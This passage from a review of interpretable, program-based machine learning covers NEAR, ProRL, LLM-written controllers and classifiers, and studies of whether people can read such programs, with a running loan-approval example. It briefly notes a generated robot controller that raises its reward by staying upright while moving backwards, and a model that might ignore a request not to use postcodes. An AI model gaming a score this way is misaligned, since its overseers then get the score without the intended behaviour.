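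The comparison favours PROPEL because it started from a simple hand-written controller that could already finish every track, although very slowly (313 seconds for a lap of G-Track), while the networks started from scratch. When the researchers started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it too failed on several tracks. At least part of its reliability therefore came from the hand-written controller, which a network could also have built on.

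PROPEL's programs also did better than networks on unfamiliar tracks, though still not very well. Five tracks give 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. The PID programs usually finished in ten of these pairings and the networks in two. The networks were faster in the two they finished. Verma and colleagues acknowledge much room for improvement.

### A network in place of the missing code

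A search that builds programs piece by piece has to judge them before they are finished. In a system called NEAR, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, do this by putting a temporary network wherever code is still missing. The aim is to minimise

s(α) + ζ(α, θ)

where α is the program's structure, θ stands for the numbers in it, s is a charge for every piece of structure, and ζ is the prediction error. For an unfinished program u, NEAR trains the temporary network together with the numbers already in the code. The error that remains is h(u). Adding the charge for the structure so far, g(u), gives the score

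f(u) = g(u) + h(u)

and the search always extends the unfinished program with the lowest score. This is a classic search method called A*.

Suppose the bank charges two points for each test in the program and one point for each percent of past applicants whose repayment the program predicts wrongly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the thresholds are fixed. The search begins with three unfinished programs:

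| Unfinished program | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse if debts exceed 40% of income, otherwise … | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B: approve if there are no missed payments, otherwise … | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| C: refuse if income is below 20,000, otherwise … | 2 | 17 | 19 |

In program A, a network that decides about everyone with modest debts lowers the error to 6%. In program C, the error stays at 17% however good the network is, because the first line rejects many people who would have repaid.

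The search extends A. Filling the gap with "approve" completes the program, but the error rises to 15% and the score to 17. Adding a second test, "approve if there are no missed payments, otherwise …", looks better. The structure now adds 4 to the score, and a network in the remaining gap leaves an error of 7%, for a score of 11. Assume that every other extension of A scores more than 12. The search then continues with the second test and fills the remaining gap with "refuse", which completes the program with an error of 8% and a score of 12.

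The search can stop there without finishing B or C. Program B scores 13 even with a network in its gap, and ordinary code should do no better than the network. This assumes the network is at least as good as any code that could replace it. If the network trains badly, h will be too high, and the search may abandon a program it should have finished. Shah and colleagues prove that if h is never too high by more than ε, the total for the chosen program is at most ε above the best possible.

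On recordings of mice, fruit flies and basketball players, NEAR outperformed searches without a network, but not the simple recurrent network used for comparison. When telling apart seven kinds of fruit fly behaviour, its program was right 87.6% of the time at best, compared with 96.3% for the recurrent network, so it made more than three times as many errors. In basketball, the better of two versions of NEAR identified the player with the ball 90.6% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the recurrent network.

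The choice of measure matters for the mice recordings. The sniffing program in Chaudhuri's survey was only two percentage points less accurate than a network, but a classifier can have high accuracy even if it misses a rare behaviour. The researchers therefore also used F1, which is high only if the program finds most of the sniffing and raises few false alarms. The network's F1 was 0.48. The two versions of NEAR averaged 0.45 and 0.37, and a search that tried programs in order of complexity reached 0.22. Shah and colleagues report a drop of at most 10% compared with the networks, but the F1 of the weaker version of NEAR was 0.11 lower than the network's, a drop of almost a quarter.

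Designers can multiply the penalty for structure by a constant to get shorter or longer programs. With a high penalty, NEAR found a very short program that detects sniffing mainly by checking whether the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. Its F1 was only 0.22. A longer program, with an F1 of 0.46, also used speed and distance but kept an adjustment for position. The link between position and sniffing looks like an accident of the recordings, and a reader who knows about mice could question it. The adjustment was harder to notice in the longer program, which the researchers describe as more difficult to interpret.

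### After 2020

Later researchers built a version of NEAR that treats the choice between pieces of code as a set of adjustable weights, and a version of PROPEL that keeps every policy provably safe during training. Chaudhuri describes both in his 2025 survey, but still lists scalability as one of the field's two broad challenges. He thinks language models guide a search well when the program follows a familiar pattern.

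A trained network is not always necessary. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present ProRL, which finds programs for factory scheduling without one. Each job in a factory consists of several operations on different machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules of thumb, such as doing the shortest operation first. ProRL's programs choose between five such rules according to the state of the factory. This is one of them, with the names of the rules written out:

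```
if   1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
         job with most work remaining first
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
         job with fewest operations remaining first
else:    shortest operation first
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are ready to start. LD measures how evenly the work is spread over the machines, JD measures how evenly the remaining time is spread over the jobs, and ST measures a similar balance for the shortest remaining operations.

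ProRL minimises the time at which the last operation finishes. It makes random changes to the structure of its best program, fits the numbers in each variant by Bayesian optimisation, and keeps whichever program produces the shortest schedule. This kind of direct search failed in TORCS. It probably works for scheduling because the language contains only sensible actions. A random driving program is likely to crash the car, but a random scheduling program still completes every job. In these tests, random scheduling programs finished 19% to 42% later than the best known schedule.

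Hu and colleagues compared ProRL with a network that chooses between the same five rules. ProRL did better on all 16 groups of test problems. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, its schedules were on average 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for the network and 7.7% for the best single rule. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the figures were 9.1%, 17.0% and 17.7%. ProRL also trained in less than a third of the time. The network was rewarded only at the end of a schedule, which made it hard to learn what each choice had contributed. ProRL avoids this problem because it is scored only on complete schedules and doesn't need to evaluate each choice.

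More powerful networks, which build or improve a schedule directly, beat ProRL on 13 of the 16 groups, but never by more than about three percentage points. CP-SAT, a conventional solver given an hour for each problem, beat it on 15. ProRL trained from scratch on every problem, so the scores do not show how a finished program would handle a new set of jobs.

Some recent systems still use networks as guides. Logic-Q, a 2025 financial trading system that Hu and colleagues mention, starts from human-written program sketches and tunes the numbers in them with the help of a trained network.

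Compared with networks, the programs ranged from making three times as many errors with the fruit flies to performing clearly better in scheduling, and much of this variation comes from what the researchers chose to compare. All the programs received ready-made quantities, such as positions or the share of free machines, and several of the networks were small or trained unreliably. A bank with well-organised records might lose little by switching to a program, but it would have to compare the program with the best network it could train.

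## Programs written and revised by language models

NDPS and NEAR both need a DSL that somebody has designed for the task and a network trained on it. A language model can take the place of both. Its training data contained a great deal of code, so it can write a plausible program in an ordinary language such as Python and then revise it. For the bank, the process would look like this:

1. The bank sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available quantities and a sample of past loans.
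2. The model writes a program.
3. The bank's computer runs the program on past loans and works out a score, such as the share of borrowers whose repayment it predicts correctly.
4. The computer sends back the program, its score and some of its mistakes, and the model writes a new version.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out. The bank uses the version with the highest score, which may not be the last one.

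In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) use this loop to write controllers for simulated robots. Parts of their design come from FunSearch (2023), which applied the loop to open problems in mathematics. Bosio and colleagues explain that earlier searches relied on DSLs because there are otherwise far too many possible programs. If a computer combined pieces of Python at random, hardly any of the results would run. A language model narrows the search differently, by rarely writing nonsense. In 360 Atari games that Ahmed and colleagues ran with generated controllers, no program crashed or chose an invalid action.

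Without a DSL, the bank also loses the protection of a language that has no term for the postcode. A Python program can use any field in the records it receives, so the bank would have to remove the postcode from the records. Asking the model not to use it would be weaker protection, because the model might not comply.

### Tuning the numbers separately

Language models are better at choosing the structure of a program than the numbers in it. Suppose the model writes a rule that refuses applicants whose debts exceed 55% of their income, when the best limit would be 40%. The program scores badly, so the loop discards the rule even though only the number was wrong.

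Bosio and colleagues avoid this by tuning every program before they judge it. Their software finds the numbers in the code and replaces them with adjustable parameters θ. The search then looks for

max over programs ( max over θ of R(program, θ) )

where R is the total reward in the simulator. The language model handles the outer search. Each time, it receives two of the best programs so far and writes a new one. For the inner search, a simple optimiser changes the numbers at random, keeps a change if the reward rises, and stops after 100 rounds. This adds little time, because ordinary processors can tune one batch of programs while the graphics chips run the language model to write the next.

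The table compares the rewards with and without the optimiser, given the same amount of time. The highest possible reward is about 1,000.

| Task | Language model alone | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Run on two legs | 159 | 252 |
| Walk on four legs | 62 | 181 |
| Walk backwards (model of a real robot) | 34 | 153 |

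The optimiser helped most with the walking robots, where small errors in the numbers can make a robot fall. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might choose better numbers without the optimiser.

Keeping a program's numbers separate from its code also makes the program easier to adapt. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write controllers for the game Flappy Bird, then changed the game's physics in eight ways. All three controllers handled some of the changes unchanged, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap between the pipes. In the five cases where a controller failed, new numbers restored full survival in three and improved survival in the other two. New numbers did not restore successful play when gravity pointed upwards, because that would have required different code.

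According to Bosio and colleagues, people can read, edit and debug their best policies, all of which have fewer than 35 lines. But the printed code is harder to follow than its length suggests. The ball-catching program makes one of its movements only if `abs(ball_pos[0] - cup_pos[0]) > -12.071`, a condition that always holds because an absolute value is never negative. In the program for the two-legged runner, a variable called `vel`, short for velocity, holds three numbers that the program's own description of its inputs lists as positions. The optimiser can find a useful weight for a quantity whatever its name, so a high score does not show that the names are right.

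### Generated controllers in Atari games

Ahmed and colleagues tested the loop on six Atari games with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model received the positions, sizes and speeds of the objects on the screen and the available actions, but no rules and no examples of good play. It had 20 games to improve its controller, and in these experiments it chose the numbers itself.

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the best controller scored +18. ReAct, a system in which a language model chooses every move, scored −17. Two other systems, PoE-World and WorldCoder, have a language model write a simulator of the game and then use the simulator to plan each move. PoE-World also scored −17, although it had a recording of a person playing, and WorldCoder scored −19. The +18 is the median of the best single-game scores from three runs, so it may overstate how well the controller usually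 plays.

The prompt also helped. The score rose sharply once the controller aimed for where the ball was going, but the researchers had already warned in the prompt that a controller reacting to current positions would act too late, and had recommended using speeds to predict movement. The model therefore got the general idea from people and worked out how to apply it to Pong.

After 100,000 steps of play, a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did worse than the programs in all six games. After 20 million steps, it did better than the programs in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but still worse in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The Pong program had needed 25,312 steps and seven calls to the language model.

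The controllers also chose actions almost seven times as fast as the network. WorldCoder needed 46 milliseconds per action, longer than an Atari frame lasts. Speed is essential in a fast game, but a bank could wait the second or so that a language model takes to answer, so the bank's main reason to prefer a program would be that people can read it.

Revising a program often made it worse. In 72% of the games, the program scored below the best earlier one in the same run, and in 28% the score fell by more than a quarter from one game to the next. The best program typically appeared around the fifth of the 20 games. The model always revised its latest program, even if an earlier one had been better, so a bad change could carry over into later versions. Some of the variation may be luck, because each version played only one game. A bank that asked a language model to improve its lending program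 would need to keep the old versions and test each new one before using it.

The loop can also improve the score without producing the intended behaviour. In several of the walking tasks, the simulated robot earns a reward for every moment it stays upright. The controller for a humanoid robot earned 473 points, but the robot typically ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started. If the bank scored programs by the share of approved loans that borrowers repay, the model could get a near-perfect score by writing a program that approves almost nobody.

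### Programs based on the environment's source code

In the games above, the language model learned only from its own experience. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, also gave it the simulator's source code, which defines what each action does and what earns a reward. They used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in Codex, a tool that lets a model open files, run code and revise its work without supervision. The finished programs received only the observations a player normally gets, and ran without a language model.

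The researchers chose 16 tasks in four groups: battles in the game StarCraft, cooperation between moving particles, small grid mazes, and landing or walking in a physics simulator. The agent could play up to 1,600 games for each task. The networks in the table below trained for about 2 million steps in StarCraft and 10 million in the other groups. Each figure is an average over the four tasks in a group, and higher is better.

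| Group | Network | Program written without source code | Program written with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (% of battles won) | 42.7 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Particles (reward) | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Grid mazes (% solved) | 28.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Landing and walking (reward) | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 |

With the source code, the programs beat these networks on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, which the program won 85% of the time and the network 95%. Zhang and colleagues also trained more elaborate networks that learn to predict the results of their actions. These networks beat the programs on four tasks, including both walking tasks.

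Some of the gaps in the table are due as much to the networks as to the programs. In the mazes, the network chose each move from what it could see at that moment, while the programs could remember what they had already seen. The researchers also selected each program by its score in a 100-game check, and the table uses scores from those checks, which may favour the programs slightly.

The programs needed much less practice than the neural networks. In a maze with a locked door, the agent reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for the best network. The advantage was small in the easier walking task, where the agent took about 530,000 steps and the best network 633,000. The step counts don't include the cost of running GPT-6 Astra, which ranged from about $1 for a maze to $26 for a particle task.

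The source code made less difference than the study's title might suggest. Programs written with it did better than programs written without it on eight tasks, worse on three and equally well on five. Those written without it already had most of the advantage over the networks. GPT-6 Astra may also have learned a good deal about these tasks in training, because they are well-known public benchmarks whose code could have been in its training data.

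The source code helped far more in experiments where the agent could not practise. It had to write a program for a robot in a simulated kitchen using only recordings of other attempts. When few of the recorded attempts had succeeded, the programs completed all four chores in 3% of trials without the source code and in 92% with it. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had made progress but not which object it had moved into place, and the source code contained the rule for working that out. A bank similarly has records of old loans and little freedom to experiment, but no source code exists for how borrowers behave.

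### How readable the programs were

Some of these programs consist of rules that a player could follow. In one StarCraft battle, a unit that shoots from a distance retreats when the nearest enemy swordfighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if it has just fired. Otherwise it attacks any enemy in range. Zhang and colleagues identified this hit-and-run behaviour in recorded battles and traced it to the lines of code that produce it.

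The same program also depends on a less obvious factor, the size of its input. The researchers did not give the programs the map's name at run time, but this one applies the rules above only if its input has 136 entries, which a comment in the code describes as the size on this map. The program can thus identify the map without its name, just as a lending program might recover a fact that the bank had removed from the records.

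Other programs contain no neural network, but their decisions are still nearly impossible to follow. One controller for a simulated hopping robot compares the robot's current state with 48,000 recorded moments and fits a formula to what the robot did in the most similar ones. The code is readable, but the reason for a particular movement lies in the recordings. Three programs for this robot averaged 25.5 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 95.0 for the best network. Across nine tasks with running, walking and hopping robots, the programs averaged 59.9 and the best type of network averaged 80.6.

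The researchers in these control studies call the programs readable based on their own inspection of the code. Zhang and colleagues explain selected listings, and Ahmed and colleagues describe how the Pong controller changed, but neither group tested whether other people could predict or correct what a program does.

A language model can also revise a program just by reading it, without running anything. When the researchers changed how much of the maze was visible, most of the old programs failed completely. GPT-6 Astra revised each of them once in this way, and the success rate returned to between 98.7% and 100%. But in battles of eight marines against nine, the same approach made the program worse. When the researchers let the marines see further, the old program won 98% of battles and the revised one won 71%.

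### Classifiers in plain code

Language models can write programs that classify people or documents in the same way. CLIPPER, which Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) present in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, asks a language model for one rule at a time. In each round the model sees up to 100 past cases and writes a Python rule that picks out a group in which most cases are positive, such as borrowers who repaid. The software then checks the rule against all the training cases and gives it the weight

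α = ½ log(p / q)

where p is the share of positive cases that the rule matches and q the share of negative ones, both measured as shares of all cases. (The actual formula includes a small correction to avoid dividing by zero.) Cases that the current rules get wrong count for more in the next round and are more likely to be in the model's next sample.

Suppose a rule matches applicants with no missed payments and debts below 30% of income. If 45% of all past borrowers matched the rule and repaid, and 5% matched it and did not repay, its weight is ½ log 9, or about 1.1. The program decides on a new applicant without using a language model. It adds the weights of all the matching rules to a baseline, here −0.5, and predicts repayment if the total is above zero. An applicant who matches only this rule has a total of 0.6, so the program predicts repayment.

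Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight datasets on subjects such as credit, strokes and reoffending, using the inexpensive model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They compared it with SLIPPER, a 1999 method that uses the same weights but finds its rules by conventional search. When both methods were limited to 100 of the 1,200 cases per round, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. SLIPPER did better when it used all the data at once. With 2,000 cases, its error was 21.3%, compared with 22.2% for a version of CLIPPER that could check draft rules against the full data.

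Writing one rule at a time was clearly better than asking for a complete program. With 1,200 cases, the error was 22.4% for the first method and 24.8% for the second. The programs were also short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the setting. But only the prompt restricts the model to simple rules. The software would accept any Python test the model wrote, so the bank would have to check that the rules were simple.

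Part of CLIPPER's accuracy comes from the model's prior knowledge of the world. When the researchers replaced the names of the quantities and categories with meaningless labels, the error with 250 cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. A model can probably infer from the names alone that education predicts income. This knowledge helps when there are few cases, but it could also bring social stereotypes into the rules.

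The benefit was much larger with text. On five sets of messages and reviews, with 750 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's 26.0%, even though both could only test whether particular words were present. Another version of CLIPPER writes code that extracts requested values from patient notes, such as blood test results, and it did this with an F1 of 93.7 out of 100. A program can therefore do some work with text without a learned component. The bank could use such code to find the length of a job in an applicant's statement, but rules that judge how stable the applicant's working life is would be much harder to write.

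Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER mainly with other readable models, so their results do not show how much accuracy a bank would lose by giving up a black-box model. They also warn that a system is not suitable for decisions about individuals just because it does well on a benchmark and its rules run as code.

In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rules for clinical predictions, either as a series of if-then tests or as a points system. The model receives statistics from the patient records and suggestions based on medical knowledge, such as sensible thresholds. It then makes small changes to the code in response to errors, and the software saves every valid version. Xu and colleagues report that the programs predict about as well as state-of-the-art methods, and compare particularly well when there are few patients or the condition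 is rare. Medical knowledge might have prevented the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because a language model would probably have associated asthma with danger. But such knowledge could also lead the model to keep a common medical belief that the records contradict.

A language model can also write only part of a program. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) adapts FunSearch so that the model writes short functions that turn raw data into numbers. Ordinary decision trees then use those numbers to make predictions. The functions and the trees both run as code, so a reader can trace a prediction back to the raw data.

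### Programs that still call a language model

A language model could also replace the network behind the bank's stability score, by answering questions about the applicant's written statement each time somebody applies. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, built classifiers of this kind. A language model first writes ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a news story contains sports terms. For every case, the model answers all ten, and logistic regression combines the answers. When there are two possible outcomes, the formula is

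log-odds = b + w₁f₁ + … + w₁₀f₁₀

where fⱼ is 1 if the model answers yes to question j and 0 if it answers no, and the weights w and baseline b come from past cases. The language model then sees the classifier's errors and how much each question contributed, and replaces the least useful questions. This repeats up to 15 times.

Butler and colleagues compared these classifiers with the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, when it chose the category directly:

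| Task | Ten questions and logistic regression | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in online comments | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 69.0% | 50.7% |

For news topics, the readable version made almost twice as many errors. The small difference on emotions could easily be chance, since each test used only about 100 cases and the results varied by several percentage points between tests. On credit risk, the language model did barely better than random guessing because it labelled 77% to 85% of the applicants as risky. It was a weak baseline, however, because it had no past cases to learn from, while the logistic regression had about 400. A bank would want to know how the ten questions compare with a black box trained on the same records.

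With this design, an employee can see which answers led to a refusal and how much each one counted. A precise question is easier to check than a single stability score, because the employee can read the statement and answer it too. But the model's reason for answering yes remains hidden, and Butler and colleagues point out that any wrong answer goes directly into the data the classifier uses. If the bank later switched to a newer model, the answers about some applicants might change, and therefore the decisions, even if the formula stayed the same.

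In the credit task, some of the best questions did not need a language model. One was whether the applicant had at least one account that had been insolvent for more than 60 days. The credit records already contain this information, so a single line of ordinary code could answer the question, and people could read every step.

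## Whether people can read the programs

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, knew of no systematic test of whether people can read programs that choose actions. They write that researchers commonly printed a few programs and called them interpretable. They suspect that proper tests were rare because participants would have to know both programming and the task.

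"Interpretable" can also mean different things. Suppose a clerk at the bank checks the rule for refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. She can follow the program if she can take an applicant's figures and reach the same decision as the computer. This ability is called simulatability. She understands the program's parts if she also knows what "debt" and "income" stand for and why a lender would compare them. She notices that the program is wrong if she realises that the records contain total debts but monthly income, so the bank refuses anyone who owes more than about twelve days' pay. She could follow the rule for years without noticing this. The bank needs readers who notice mistakes so that it can correct its program, but most tests measure only whether people can follow the steps.

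### Symbolic but unreadable

Calling something a program does not guarantee that people can read it. Bashir and colleagues point out that even a neural network is a program in a language whose operations add layers and units. Decision trees look much more readable because every step compares one quantity with one number, but a tree can need an enormous number of these simple steps.

Suppose a Pong player should move its paddle up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle. A language that can compare the two heights needs one test, `ball > paddle`. An ordinary tree can only compare each height with a fixed number. If heights run from 0 to 160, the tree might split the paddle's height into 16 bands and check, within each band, whether the ball is above the middle. It would begin like this:

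```
if paddle <= 80:
    if paddle <= 40:
        if paddle <= 20:
            if paddle <= 10:
                if ball > 5:   up
                else:          down
            else:
                if ball > 15:  up
                else:          down
```

The other 14 bands follow the same way. The whole tree has 31 tests and can still choose the wrong direction when the two heights are less than five units apart. Anyone can follow it, since each decision takes only five tests. But a reader would have to study many of the numbers before realising that the tree compares two heights.

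VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong has 384 tests and 385 outcomes. If the tree were evenly balanced, a decision would take about nine tests, so a patient person could work out any single move. Understanding the tree's overall strategy would be far harder than understanding that of the language model's Pong controller, whose main idea is contained in one expression. VIPER's tree for the running robot has 4,878 tests, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 13 hours to read them once.

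### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses measures that a computer can take. It adopts Zachary Lipton's distinction between working out a single decision and reading the whole program. It estimates the effort of the first from the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the effort of the second from the program's size in bytes. A large tree can do well on time and badly on size, because each decision uses only one path through it.

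Computing time can be misleading, because software often speeds up a network by multiplying whole tables of numbers at once, which nobody can do on paper. Kohler and colleagues dealt with this by "unfolding" each policy, rewriting it as plain Python with every operation written out and performed in order. One of their examples is for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With names added for the three actions, its formulas are:

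```
left  =  0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575
coast = -0.205*s[0] + 22.592*s[1] - 0.630
right = -0.763*s[0] +  8.237*s[1] + 0.054
```

Here `s[0]` is the car's position and `s[1]` its velocity, and the program takes the action with the highest value. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets the values −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the values are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the program pushes left. In both cases it pushes the car the way it is already going, like someone pushing a child on a swing. A reader can calculate each decision with six multiplications, but has to work through several cases, or recognize the similarity to a swing, to see the strategy.

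The researchers distilled existing networks into roughly 40,000 policies for tasks ranging from balancing a pole to Atari games. The policies were linear formulas like the one above, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and small neural networks. Earlier user studies had found that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations, and that the size of a tree also matters. Measuring readability by computing time gave a similar result, with trees ahead of networks, but only after unfolding. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got nearly the same score whatever their size. When readability was measured in bytes, a network could score as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to read in full than a very deep tree.

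No kind of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A tree did best in Pong, but a small neural network did best in Lunar Lander. In the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs at every moment, none of the policies reached the score that Kohler and colleagues counted as solving the game. They also tried to predict the readability of good policies from the features of each task. When they measured readability by computing time, the number of inputs mattered far more than any other feature. A bank that can decide on loans with a dozen well-chosen inputs may therefore find a readable program more easily than one that uses hundreds.

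The agreement with user studies is encouraging, but it concerns only the rough order of a few kinds of model, and nobody read these 40,000 policies. A computer multiplies a velocity by 30.830 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but most people would need a calculator. Variable names don't affect computing time either. Writing `velocity` instead of `s[1]` would help a reader, but the longer program would score worse on a measure based on bytes.

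Bashir and colleagues use language models as substitute readers instead. Their measure, LINT, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the program and explains it in everyday terms. It may mention numbers, but it must avoid jargon and must not go through the code line by line.
2. A second copy of the model checks the explanation for programming terms. If it finds any, the first has to write another.
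3. A third copy, which has never seen the program, tries to rebuild it from the explanation and a description of the programming language. It makes five attempts.
4. Ordinary code compares the behaviour of each attempt with that of the original and keeps the best result.

For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, rebuild(explain(π)))

where π is a program and B is the similarity in behaviour, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.

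The researchers tested the measure on programs they expected to be readable or unreadable, using GPT-4 for all three roles. For ten simple tasks, such as finding a square root or playing tic-tac-toe, they compared ordinary C programs with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. All the ordinary programs scored 1 and all the contest entries scored 0. For the strategy game MicroRTS, they made programs harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

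| MicroRTS programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by automated search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The score fell each time, as it should. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt versions of the searched programs matched the originals no better than other programs picked at random from the same set, which agreed with the originals on 73.3% of actions.

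A poor explanation can still get a high score. In one of the published examples, a line of the program orders units to attack any enemy in range, but the explanation says they stay idle to guard the base. The model that rebuilt the program also had the description of the language, and it wrote the correct line anyway. A person who read only the explanation would have been misled. GPT-4 could probably write the square-root program from the words "square root" alone, so a perfect score on it might mean that GPT-4 recognised a familiar task, not that the code was clear.

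Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have more information about a game than the people meant to learn from the program, or less about an unusual language. They still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also warn against searching for programs that maximise the score, because the search might find ones that lead the model to break the rules for explanations. For the bank, the main limitation is that LINT rewards an accurate copy. If the explanation repeated the comparison of total debts with monthly income, the rebuilt program would make the same mistake and get full marks.

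### Asking people to follow a tree

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a network to play Ms. Pac-Man, fitted a decision tree to its choices, and tested whether 50 people could follow the tree. Each participant looked at the tree and four situations from the game, and worked out which action the tree would take. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts and conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust.

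The questions show how little a person needs to understand in order to follow a program. One of them gave feature 2 as 6187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6892.513. A network had computed these features from the screen, and they have no known meaning, which the researchers list as a limitation. A tree from an earlier version of the study, Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tests the same three features. It would handle the question like this:

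- Feature 12 is at most 14173.283, so go left.
- Feature 4 is at most 2304.729, so go left.
- Feature 2 is at most 6694.608, so go left and choose action 7.

Someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could get this right, but they could not tell whether the tree was moving the player away from a ghost or toward a piece of fruit, or whether action 7 was a mistake.

The 50 participants may have read this older tree, because the worked example for the new one does not fit the questions. That example tests features 13, 7 and 11, with limits between 0.81 and 20.08. The older method fitted its tree to only 36 selected situations, whereas the new method uses every situation the network met while playing. Qian and colleagues also cut their printed trees to three levels to make them legible, but measured performance with the full trees. The printed tree is therefore not the one that matched the network's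 score in Ms. Pac-Man. A bank that did the same would show its employees a summary of the program that makes the decisions, which brings back the problem with explanations that premise 1 was meant to exclude.

Both studies used a single tree, so they cannot show whether people would have done better with a different kind of program. The 30 participants in the earlier study all had training in reinforcement learning and might find such a tree easier to follow than people without that training would.

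### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides much stronger evidence, from four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. For some, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant. For others, it used eight features. Half of each group could see the formula, and the other half saw only its result. The two models made the same rounded predictions for all ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

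In the first experiment, 1,250 people each practiced on ten apartments and were tested on twelve. For each test apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the prediction. Those who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. A program that people can read in full can therefore be harder for them to follow than one they know only from examples of its predictions.

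Seeing the simple formula did not make people follow the model's advice more closely, although they would have done better on average by accepting it. They did report slightly more confidence in the simple visible model than in the hidden eight-feature one. Trust ratings, like those in the Ms. Pac-Man studies, may therefore be a poor guide to how people use a program.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so the predicted price was much too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw a formula again made larger errors. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with a model.

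The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, and got similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and could then revise their estimates. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers in a formula distract people from the apartment, and that people who have already thought about the apartment are more likely to have noticed its odd layout.

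The fourth experiment tested this idea with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the formula again corrected the model less than those who could not. With it, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

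These results count against the idea that people will notice a program's mistakes just because they can read it. But the participants were members of the public judging one apartment after another, and nobody asked them to find faults in the formula or change it. The researchers, who had read the formula to find faults, saw that it gave bathrooms a very high value whatever the number of bedrooms, and used this to design an apartment it would get wrong. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Specialists have also found a fault in a Pong agent by reading its tree.

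A bank would have both kinds of reader. An employee who spends a week looking for bad rules before the program goes into use is much like the researchers, and might well find the confusion between monthly income and total debts. A clerk who processes forty applications a day is more like the participants, and seeing the rules each time could make the clerk less likely to question a strange result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having people make their own estimate before they see the model's, warning them about unusual cases, and keeping the formula hidden until they ask for it.

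## Whether a program's terms mean what their names say

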